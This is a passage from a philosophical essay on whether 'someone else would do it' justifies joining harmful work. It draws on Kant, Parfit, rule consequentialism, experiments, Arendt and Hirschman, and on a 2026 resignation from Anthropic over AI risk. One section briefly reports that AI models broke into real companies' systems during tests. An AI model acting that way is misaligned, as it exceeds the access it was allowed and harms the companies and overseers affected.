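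Parfit's other examples suggest that the test is unreliable with conditional maxims. If everybody followed the maxim "Don't speak until others have spoken", no conversation would ever start, but there is nothing wrong with following it. The parallel maxim for the applicants is "I will refuse once enough others have refused". If all hundred adopt it, nobody refuses first, so nobody can act on it. Most people would think better of someone who held this maxim than of someone who held the maxim of conditional acceptance, yet it does worse in Kant's test.

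Parfit also argued that Kant overlooked mixed maxims, which are sometimes wrong to act on and sometimes not. An egoist who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward does nothing wrong, even though nobody could will universal egoism. "I will take harmful work when someone else otherwise would" seems to be a mixed maxim, since it would also cover a humane prison guard who takes the place of a brutal one. Parfit proposed dropping maxims and asking instead whether we could will that everyone does what the agent is intentionally doing, including the relevant effects she foresees. On this test, George's act would be described as working slowly on nerve gas to keep out a zealot. He might well be able to will that everyone in his position does that, in which case a critic would need a different objection to his taking the job.

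### Rules for nearly everyone

A utilitarian can ask a simpler version of "what if everyone did that?" by comparing the results if everyone does something with the results if nobody does. If all the reluctant applicants accept, 100 people work on the weapons, compared with 40 if they all refuse. They should refuse as long as a filled post does more harm than the job does good to the person who holds it. Utilitarians count the victims wherever they live, so George can't discount the harm because the gas is meant for other people.

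Smart, however, reports in Smart and Williams an argument by David Lyons that any good reason for breaking a rule is also a good reason for writing an exception into it. "Do not walk on the grass" becomes "do not walk on the grass unless few other people do". "Refuse harmful work" would become "refuse harmful work unless enough others are going to accept it", which the older chemist could accept. Smart thought that cases where people must decide without knowing what the others will do needed separate treatment. The hundred applicants are in this position if they all have to answer on the same day.

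Rule consequentialists avoid some of the difficulty by assessing a whole moral code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early version from George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the rule aims at the good of mankind but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, gives Brad Hooker's modern version, on which an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would produce the greatest expected well-being if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalised it. Hooker took the overwhelming majority to be 90%.

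Suppose that 90% of the 140 applicants have grown up with the rule "never do harmful work, even if someone else will". Then 126 refuse, 14 accept and 86 posts stay empty. Only 60 would stay empty if just the reluctant applicants refused, but here most of the eager ones have absorbed the rule too. A rule consequentialist can therefore tell even George to refuse, because if nearly everybody had learned the rule, his rival would probably have learned it as well.

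But in Williams's story the rival hasn't learned it. Since Hooker assumed that a tenth of people would not accept the code, the best code must include some advice about dealing with them. That advice might be to refuse unless your replacement would do far more harm, and then George could take the job. The choice of 90% also affects how good the rule looks. Hooker and Fletcher's *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* compares theories that assess rules at one level of acceptance with theories that assess them at every level. When fewer than about 29% of the applicants accept the rule against harmful work, those who accept it lose jobs but every post is still filled. If every level of acceptance counts equally, the rule empties about 36 posts on average, compared with 86 at 90% acceptance.

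### How people judge a fisherman

People who have never read Kant also ask what would happen if everyone did something. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested how they use the question. In the main story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will use it, so he would do no damage.

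In one version, none of the others are interested in the hook. In another, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the lake. The analysis included answers from about 600 people. Of those who read that the others weren't interested, 76% thought it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 44% of those who read that the others were holding back, even though the effects of John's act were the same in both versions.

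The participants might just have thought that John should follow the others' example. Levine and colleagues tested this with 250 people by varying the danger to the fish while the others still refused to use the hook. When any number of people could use the hook safely, 93% approved of John using it, compared with 51% when too many users would wipe out the fish.

They argued that people judge an act by imagining everyone feeling free to do it, rather than everyone doing it. If they imagined everyone doing it, they would have to conclude that becoming a dentist is wrong. But most people who feel free to become dentists don't want to.

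Another story bears on George because its main character, John, runs a tour boat and doesn't need fish for his business. A new engine oil would increase his profits and the fishermen's, but would destroy the fish if too many people used it. Participants still approved of John using the oil less often when the fishermen also wanted to use it (42%) than when they didn't (71%). They evidently cared about the harm to everyone, not only about whether John could get what he wanted. That concern is closer to the utilitarian question than to the version of Kant's test that the hotel owner passes.

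Many people reasoned in other ways. When Levine and colleagues asked the same participants about different numbers of interested fishermen, 55% always approved of John's using the hook and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the number at which the fish would be in danger. In another experiment, 180 children aged 4 to 11 judged two stories, such as one about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. Most gave the same answer to both, while 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction. Levine and colleagues advised caution about the children's results because that experiment included fewer checks.

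John relies on other people not using the hook, whereas the applicant relies on other people being willing to take the job. Levine and colleagues did consider a "pessimistic" way of judging, which assumes that everyone who wants to use the hook will use it, so one more user does no harm once the fish are doomed. The older chemist reasons in much the same way. But the participants had to accept that the others would not use the hook, so the experiments don't show what people think of that reasoning when it is correct.

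*Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a later review, treats asking "what if everybody did that?" as similar to working out what everyone could agree to. The hundred applicants would find that difficult because each has to guess what the others are guessing. *How do People Universalize?* describes the same difficulty in a queue that people have stopped respecting.

### "Some people do A and some don't"

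Smart objected that some people may do A while others don't, so "everybody does A" and "no one does A" aren't the only possibilities. An applicant is choosing only for herself, so on his view she should base her decision on what the others will actually do.

Smart applied this even to an example from Brandt, in which the government of wartime England asks people to keep their homes no warmer than 50°F to save fuel. A utilitarian Frenchman living there reasons that nearly everybody will comply, that one warm house will do no harm, and that he will be much more comfortable at 70°F. Smart agreed that he ought to use the fuel if he can keep it secret, though other people should condemn and punish him if they find out. One objection is that the result would be disastrous if everyone reasoned like this. Smart replied that the Frenchman's reasoning includes the factual premise that very few people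 will reason this way.

The applicant can give a similar reply, but the Frenchman relies on most people not reasoning as he does, while she relies on at least 60 others accepting the job, perhaps because they reason as she does.

Smart's advice is hard to apply when she is unsure about the others. Suppose she thinks each of the other 99 reluctant applicants has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the rest. The chance that 40 or more refuse, so that her refusal leaves a post unfilled, is then about 2%. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, it is about 98%. A fairly small mistake about how likely the others are to refuse would reverse what she ought to do.

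A few refusals can do harm if the eager applicants also work harder, as George's rival would. Suppose each reluctant worker does one unit of harm, each eager worker does two, and the employer chooses at random among the willing applicants.

| Reluctant applicants who refuse | Posts filled | Eager workers hired | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 29 | about 129 |
| 40 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
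| 52 | 88 | 40 | 128 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The first 40 refusals increase the harm, because eager workers take some of the places. At least 52 people have to refuse before the harm is lower than if nobody had. An applicant who expects to be one of ten refusers can use the older chemist's argument for accepting, but if all hundred refuse, they reduce the harm by more than a third.

Smart also asked what the Frenchman should do if everyone in England were a rational utilitarian like himself. Each person would need to know what the others would do before deciding. Smart suggested a mixed strategy, in which each person leaves the decision to chance, for instance by throwing dice and using extra fuel only after a certain run of sixes. A few warm houses would do some good, but the ideal probability of disobeying would be so small that in practice everybody might as well comply.

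Deciding at random whether to refuse wouldn't help the applicants if they would all do equal harm in the job. If a filled post does more harm than good, the first forty refusals make things no worse and each later one makes them better, so the best probability of refusing is 100%.

They would still need a way to rely on one another. Smart drew on David Lewis's and Thomas Schelling's work on conventions, which explains how people can coordinate without a rule. For example, two parachutists who land separately in enemy country will both head for the bridge if it is the only obvious landmark on their maps. Applicants might coordinate through a public pledge to refuse the job that binds nobody until, say, 60 people have signed it. Each could then sign without waiting for someone else to go first, and nobody would lose a job for nothing.

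### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Some decision theorists would say that Smart's applicant is wrong to treat the others' choices as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose the other prisoner is an exact copy of me, with the same information. I can't influence him, but he will reach the same conclusion I do. So we will either both betray or both stay loyal, and I do better by staying loyal.

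Tomasik, in *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative*, reads Kant this way. A person's maxim is the algorithm she runs when she decides, and she should choose as if she were deciding for every instance of that algorithm. She can't get the answer she wants by describing her maxim cleverly, since the maxim is the reasoning she actually uses. Tomasik admits that it is hard to work out which choices are linked in this way, and that he hasn't fully answered the question "But if everyone did that?"

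If the hundred reluctant applicants reason in exactly the same way, they will all accept or all refuse. They should refuse, even if the eager workers do twice as much harm. But if only 30 people reason as she does and the other 70 will accept regardless, the 30 refusing together would leave no post empty. At least 41 people, including her, would have to reason this way for one post to go unfilled. Someone who thinks that only the effects of her own act matter will say that she shouldn't count the others' refusals at all, since hers doesn't cause them.

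Joe Carlsmith considered this theory in his 2025 essay about joining Anthropic, though he applied it to companies, not job applicants. If the AI race is like a prisoner's dilemma, a company that follows the policy it wants everyone to follow might have to stop on its own. He objected that some current and potential developers profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would continue whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't correlated with the company's, so the company can't choose on their behalf. He allowed that some theories might tell a company to follow the policy those developers would adopt if they had better views, but he found this less natural. He still supports enforced agreements to hold everyone back, which don't require developers to reason alike.

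He also mentioned the idea of following a policy one would have chosen before knowing one's own position. He did not work out what this implies for people who take jobs at harmful institutions, and relied on a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the safety researchers he knows are right to work at AI companies.

His objection is stronger for companies than for their employees. One company that races regardless may be able to build a dangerous system by itself, so the others can't prevent it just by stopping. The 40 eager applicants would take the job whatever others did, but they can't fill 100 posts. A researcher could therefore agree with Carlsmith that a lab shouldn't stop unilaterally and still think that she and others like her could slow a particular lab by refusing to work there. She would have to believe that there are enough of them, and that the lab can't easily manage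 with fewer people or train new ones.

George can't use this argument, since there is only one post and his rival is eager to have it. If the rival had been as reluctant as George, they could have left the post empty by both refusing.

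## Is it defensible to join a harmful institution in order to moderate it?

The older chemist wants George in the laboratory partly because George would hold the research back. He may be doing something similar himself. He doesn't much like chemical weapons, but he has enough influence to get George a job developing them, and he is using it to keep a zealot out. People who join or stay in an institution they think harmful often say they believe it will do less harm with them inside.

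### The case for the lesser evil

The argument for joining is strongest when the institution will carry on whoever takes the post, but the person who takes it can affect how much harm the institution does. The reluctant candidate must also intend to reduce the harm and have no better way of doing so from outside. If she then refuses, the victims will be worse off. They would presumably want her to accept, just as the captives beg Jim to shoot. She needn't be a consequentialist to find this persuasive, and a critic can fairly ask whether she would be refusing for their sake or to keep her own hands clean.

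Some people have done a great deal of good by working inside harmful institutions. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, the lawyer Hans Calmeyer ran the office that decided doubtful cases of Jewish descent. He approved thousands of petitions, many on evidence he must have known was weak or false, and so saved people from deportation. If he had refused on principle to administer racial laws, somebody else, probably stricter, would have made the decisions. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, honoured him in 1992. But he also rejected many petitions, and many of the people he rejected died, so his reputation is still in dispute.

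Calmeyer could at least see what he was achieving, because each approval protected a particular person. George would have to guess how fast his rival would have worked, and the good he did would be that some discoveries were never made.

### Arendt on the officials who stayed

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, discussed a much less attractive use of the argument in "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship" (1964). After the war, officials who had kept their posts under Hitler said that they had stayed to prevent worse things and that those who withdrew had thought only of saving their own souls. Arendt replied that this defense might have made sense if the officials had tried to overthrow the regime early on.

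Arendt thought that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that it is an evil. An official who signs a decree because his replacement would have written a harsher one has to live with having signed it, and the next decree may be only slightly worse. She argued that the Nazi government used this reasoning deliberately, to accustom officials and the public to evil. A series of lesser anti-Jewish measures came before the mass murder, and people accepted each one on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

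The argument for staying in a harmful institution to moderate it has no stopping point, because it gets stronger as the institution gets worse. Suppose an official can always make a measure a tenth less deadly than his replacement would. If the harsher version would kill ten people, he saves one by staying. If it would kill a million, he saves a hundred thousand.

A consequentialist may accept this, since a hundred thousand lives are worth saving. Arendt's other criticism is that the official also helps the institution to run. She held that adults support a government rather than simply obey it, and that no ruler could do much if enough people withheld their support. Like a pledge among reluctant applicants, this depends on numbers, and one person's refusal will not bring down a dictatorship. But a moderate official may give the institution a respectability that a zealot can't. His colleagues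 and the public can tell themselves that a decent man wouldn't be there if things were really so bad. If his respectability keeps the institution going, it is false that the same work would get done without him.

Ben Green made a related charge against technology companies in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021). He described "ethics-washing", in which companies adopt the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to behave differently. An ethics team could serve this purpose even if every member were sincere.

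Arendt's comparison has limits. She was writing about a regime under which open opposition could mean death, and she accepted complete powerlessness as an excuse. Researchers at an American AI company can argue with their managers, resign and talk to journalists. These options make moderation more likely to work, but they also give researchers less excuse for complying.

### Leaving and complaining

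*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people respond when a firm or other organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when managers know that the person making it might leave. But the people who care most about quality, who would have complained loudest, are often the first to go. The Nigerian railways, for example, stayed bad even when lorries competed with them, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries.

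People who leave an organisation usually escape what is wrong with it. Hirschman noticed that they can't if it produces a "public evil", which harms members and non-members alike. A researcher who resigns from a dangerous AI lab, for example, faces the same danger as before. She may feel that she has to stay, and feel it more strongly as the lab becomes more dangerous. Hirschman had in mind officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. He thought that people in this position tend to stay too long, and that opportunists can easily pass off their staying as public spirit. He also borrowed an observation from James Thomson, a former official, that the government tamed its doubters by treating them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and so easy to discount. Since nobody can really escape a public evil, Hirschman thought the choice was between objecting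 from inside and resigning to object from outside.

Arendt's and Hirschman's criticisms suggest three conditions for moderating an institution from inside. The insider needs to change what the institution does. She needs a fixed limit that she chose in advance, because the lesser-evil argument doesn't provide one. And she needs to be able to leave, because otherwise her managers needn't fear losing her, and to speak, because otherwise nobody outside can check whether she is achieving anything.

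George would do badly on all of these. He would have some influence, but only until someone noticed how slowly he was working. Williams doesn't mention any limit on what George would agree to do. With small children and poor health, George could hardly afford to resign, and he couldn't tell anyone what he was doing without losing the job.

### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his posts on X, in which he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought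 people at Anthropic had, but believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon replied that a private company shouldn't take such a gamble, and that trying to solve the safety problem at speed would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better option. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

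He did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. In an interview for Mills (2026), *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that anyone under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports his view that no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

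Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right and that people there believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as believing that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He described the risk from current models as low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees are the most concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Marks attributed companies' decision to keep building to commercial pressure and the fear of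 less responsible competitors.

This doesn't fit Arendt's prediction very well, since Hubinger and Marks clearly haven't forgotten the danger. But a person can remember the danger and still exaggerate how bad the alternative is. If Coxon is right about the paranoia, Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much worse the world would be if a competitor led. The lesser-evil argument depends on that estimate as much as on the danger of their own work. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks life inside the labs distorts judgement in another way. He believes Coxon is sincere, but he thinks human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He says people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that affects their forecasts. Lambert and Coxon disagree about almost everything else, but both give an insider reason to check her estimates with people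 outside the labs.

Coxon and Hubinger may also both have chosen reasonably, because they had different jobs. Pretraining makes models more capable, and the company would lose little restraint if a pretraining researcher left. Hubinger's team looks for ways to make the models safe. If Anthropic would carry on regardless, Hubinger's leaving might make its models more dangerous. That defence depends on how much he influences what the company does. It also depends heavily on work that hasn't yet succeeded, since he himself reports that nobody has a plan.

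### What followed the resignation

Five days later Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, when he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", had reached about 6 million. paddo thinks the difference came from people still inside confirming what Coxon said. If so, exit and voice worked together, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger would have had the same effect alone. Lambert gives more weight to timing. Over the summer, AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and OpenAI's models had produced a mathematical breakthrough, so the public was ready to listen. Coxon had also arranged a story with The Wall Street Journal beforehand. These explanations are compatible, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

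Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published just before, called for slower development, and Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreeing with it. Both executives promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but asked why the industry should police itself, especially as Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

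On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, along with former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the same hearing that they were intensely focused on safety. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the four companies could not put a number on the worst-case risk. By then President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", had signed an agreement with the companies that largely leaves them to police themselves.

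Coxon drew a lot of attention and helped change what executives say, but he achieved very little that binds anyone. It would be unfair to expect more within a month. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had also signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Nolan thinks such concerns were part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated the break-ins. OpenAI resumed after two weeks, under tighter controls. People who sign a letter and keep their jobs can evidently have some influence too, although these signatories got their chance only after an embarrassing accident.

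### How much influence insiders have

Researchers have studied influence more closely among people who work on AI ethics issues such as fairness and privacy. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Coworkers were generally friendly to the ethics staff and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff had little authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion and personal relationships.

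Ali and colleagues found three main obstacles. Managers cared most about launching products, and teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changes would delay the launch. Companies rewarded staff for improving numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and the benefits of an ethical change are hard to measure. One intern at a company that depended on users' engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, and he never saw any. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the ethics staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

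Some insiders got results by consulting early or by presenting an ethical problem as a flaw in the product. One woman said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" at work. This is sensible and may have improved many products, but it leaves her unable to object to a harmful product that works well. Her case is a mild version of what worried Arendt, because the insider becomes effective by no longer mentioning the concerns that brought her there.

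The study describes the industry before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and more than a hundred people the researchers contacted didn't take part, some because of confidentiality agreements. But newer interviews contain similar complaints. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), AI practitioners describe an exhaustion that the paper calls ethical fatigue. One was tired of raising fairness when "every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines" (KPIs are performance targets).

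The profit motive doesn't seem to be the only obstacle for insiders, who can also struggle where nearly everyone shares a good cause. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) studied a case close to this in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, in police work, research, charities and business. These people weren't ethics staff at technology companies, and nearly all wanted to protect victims, but their concerns still often went nowhere. A researcher who thought that future users should help to design a tool had neither the money nor the contacts to involve them, and lost motivation. One developer said that ethics was a matter for whoever uses the technology. An investigator who dealt in personal data left the final check to the courts.

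Some concerns did change the systems. The designers of a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they didn't require accounts and added a quick-exit button. Another team left photographs out of a tool for workers because of the risk of harm, even though frontline staff wanted them. In both cases, the people who raised the concern were also designing the system. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on participants' accounts without observing the work, and 14 interviews can't show how common any of this is. Still, the pattern suggests that a would-be moderator should care more about who makes the decision than about how many colleagues agree with her.

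Safety researchers at frontier labs probably have more influence than the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues met, since their companies now describe safety as central and have delayed some work because of it. But they face even stronger pressure from launches, because their managers fear that a competitor will get ahead.

### A promise to stop

For several years Anthropic appeared to have a fixed limit. Its safety charter, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. Hubinger defended commitments of this kind in "RSPs Are Pauses Done Right", a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that they were a better way to get a pause than demanding one immediately, because they spell out in advance when a company must stop and what would allow it to start again.

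In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge, arguing that if it paused on its own, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make everyone less safe. That may be true, but people gave the same reason for founding and joining Anthropic, and it was just as strong when the company made the pledge. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage and others might carry on. If the existence of less cautious rivals is enough to cancel the promise, the promise never limited Anthropic's racing against them.

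Anthropic could reply that it had hoped its rivals or governments would adopt similar rules, and that when they didn't, keeping the pledge would have been a useless sacrifice. It also changed the policy publicly, which is better than quietly ignoring it. These are decent points, but they mean that the pledge depended on what other companies did, and an employee who joined because of it might have wanted to know that. The company has since said that it will "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports, but that statement doesn't specify any result or danger that would make the company stop.

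OpenAI has weakened a smaller commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its decision to "deprioritize safety drills" because it was moving towards continuous testing of its safeguards. Continuous testing may well be better than occasional drills, so this change is harder to criticise, but outsiders can more easily check whether a company has held a drill than whether it is testing continuously.

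Employees of these companies can still set limits of their own. The argument about rivals applies less strongly to an employee's limit, because her resignation doesn't give anyone control of the industry, but for the same reason her limit has less effect.

### Whether insiders can leave and speak

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and pointed out that he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. He still had equity in OpenAI, so he could probably afford to leave more easily than a new graduate with small children. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also testified in New York, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him his shares. OpenAI later stopped enforcing such agreements.

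Some people leave for a company they consider more careful. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, and Coxon followed them because he thought Anthropic more cautious. But this gave OpenAI a formidable competitor, and Marks lists fear of competitors among the reasons companies keep building. Resigning to do the same work more responsibly elsewhere can therefore speed up the race.

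The law only partly protects insiders who speak out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that whistleblower protections are generally weaker for private employees than for public ones, and that private companies build most of the leading models. Later that year, California passed SB 53, which protects some frontier-lab employees who report serious dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI's "speak-up culture" at 25%, because its policy for raising concerns guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. One of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had left his company because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem around a launch, and realised that nothing would protect him if he reported it.

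Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggests that senior safety staff at Anthropic can speak unusually freely, since few companies would let a manager announce that their industry may kill everyone. But Anthropic has issued similar warnings for years, so Hubinger was not contradicting the company. If people come to expect such statements from its safety staff, they may discount them, as Washington did with its official dissenters. A harder test of this freedom would be an employee saying publicly that a particular model was unsafe in the week the company wanted to release it.

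Outside evaluators could reduce the need for such courage. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". If he and Altman keep their promise about access, independent evaluators will learn much of what an insider knows without helping to build the models. Researchers who want to find out what a lab is doing and tell the public may then no longer have to work there, as long as the companies let evaluators publish what they find. But evaluators won't decide what Anthropic trains next, and neither do most of its own safety researchers.

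## When is "someone else would do it" a rationalization?

Hinton consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop because less careful rivals would carry on. We can ask whether such a claim is true and whether it is the person's actual reason for acting. A chemist who takes a weapons job for the salary might tell his friends that the laboratory would only have hired someone else. He may be right about the laboratory, but he is rationalizing, because he would have taken the job even if it would otherwise have stayed empty. Another chemist takes the job only to keep out a zealous rival who, it turns out, never applied. He is mistaken about the rival but isn't rationalizing, because he did take the job for that reason.

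A person can also believe that someone else would do it and still not accept that as an excuse. Andrew Fastow was chief financial officer of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, and he served a six-year sentence after concealing its losses. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to saying that murder is all right if someone else would have done it.

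### How people excuse themselves

In "Techniques of Neutralization" (1957), the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept the rules they break, but learn excuses that suspend a rule for the occasion. An offender may deny that he was responsible, deny that he hurt anyone, say that the victim deserved it, attack the people who condemn him, or plead loyalty to his friends. Sykes and Matza thought that these excuses often come before the offence and help to make it possible.

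The replacement argument is closer to a denial of injury than to a denial of responsibility. George wouldn't be claiming that anything forced him into the laboratory, only that nobody is worse off if the research would have happened anyway. The criminologist Carl Klockars recorded a pure example in *The Professional Fence* (1974), his study of a dealer in stolen goods whom he called Vincent. Vincent reasoned that if he didn't buy the goods somebody else would, so he might as well have the profit. The older chemist goes further, telling George that the other man would do worse, so taking the job would be a good deed.

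The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement covers both versions. Bandura held that most people refrain from harm because they expect to condemn themselves for it, but that they can selectively switch off this reaction. They claim a worthy purpose for the harm, give it a harmless name, compare it with something worse, play down its results, pass responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group, or blame and dehumanise the victims. Vincent plays down the results. A chemist who points to his zealous rival compares himself with something worse and also claims a worthy purpose.

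The theory explains how such thoughts affect people, but it can't show that the thoughts are wrong. A soldier who fights to stop a massacre justifies violence by its worthy purpose, and he may be right.

Diffusion of responsibility is the best known of these ideas, and it fits the replacement argument least well. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, then played a recording of a participant who seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought that only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought that four others were listening. Falk and his colleagues point out that in such experiments anyone who decides to help does help. George, by contrast, can't stop the research by refusing. The students could also hope that someone else would help, while George expects someone else to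 do the work he objects to.

### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and his colleagues ran an experiment on a situation like George's. They showed 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, a video of mice dying in gas. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have one healthy young mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. If even one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Everyone who took the money got €10, whatever the others did.

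Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% had the mouse killed. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, and all the mice were killed. The difference between the two percentages is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Reasoning about results can explain the higher figure. Suppose a member thinks there is a chance *b* that all seven others will refuse. By refusing, she gives up €10 for certain and saves the mice with probability *b*. If she cares only about results, she should refuse only if saving the mice is worth more to her than €10 divided by *b*. That is €20 if *b* is one in two and €1,000 if it is one in a hundred. People behaved roughly this way, in that those who thought their own choice less likely to matter took the money much more often. But 17.9% of those who were certain that refusing would save nothing refused anyway, as George would.

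The mice came from laboratories that had no use for them and would otherwise have gassed them all, but the participants learned this only afterwards. So Falk and his colleagues could truthfully have said that the mice would have died anyway, and their experiment saved some of them.

They repeated the test with a new choice, between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups, the charity got €120 if all eight members gave up their money and nothing otherwise. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, against 58.3% in the groups, and no group made a donation. When the groups learned this and chose again, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points, while people deciding alone hardly changed. In a further version the members chose one after another, and once someone had kept the money and so ruled out the donation, nearly everyone after them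 kept it too.

If people were using the others as an excuse, one might expect them to exaggerate how selfish the others would be. To check this, Falk and his colleagues paid 87 uninvolved observers to estimate the chance that all seven other members would choose the charity. The observers' estimates were about the same as the participants', and both were far above the true chance of about 0.2%. So the participants, if anything, underestimated how likely it was that someone else would make the selfish choice.

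That settles whether their belief was honest, but not whether it moved them. Someone who would have killed the mice if the choice were hers alone didn't need the belief as a reason. When people decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% killed it, but the groups were deciding about eight mice. Falk and his colleagues estimated from people's choices and beliefs that only about 9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. On that estimate, most of the 58.6% who took the money in groups did so because they thought the mice would die anyway. The estimate depends on many assumptions, and nobody can say whether the belief moved any particular participant.

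### Does it help if everyone thinks the act is wrong?

Bartling and Özdemir's *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023) studies the "replacement excuse" among people who can turn down a profitable deal but know that a competitor may take it. The paper concludes that a clear social norm against the selfish choice may limit the excuse's effect on behaviour. A 2017 version stated without qualification that people don't use the excuse where such a norm exists, and become more selfish where there is none.

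In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman had five buyers and five sellers trade for real money, with each trade cancelling a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The early trades were quite profitable, but the last ones left a buyer and a seller only 20 cents to divide. In two versions of the market, each trader could make only a limited number of trades, so anyone who held back reduced the total. In these versions, 16% and 32% of traders tried to make the last trades. When any trader could make all the trades that others turned down, 83% tried.

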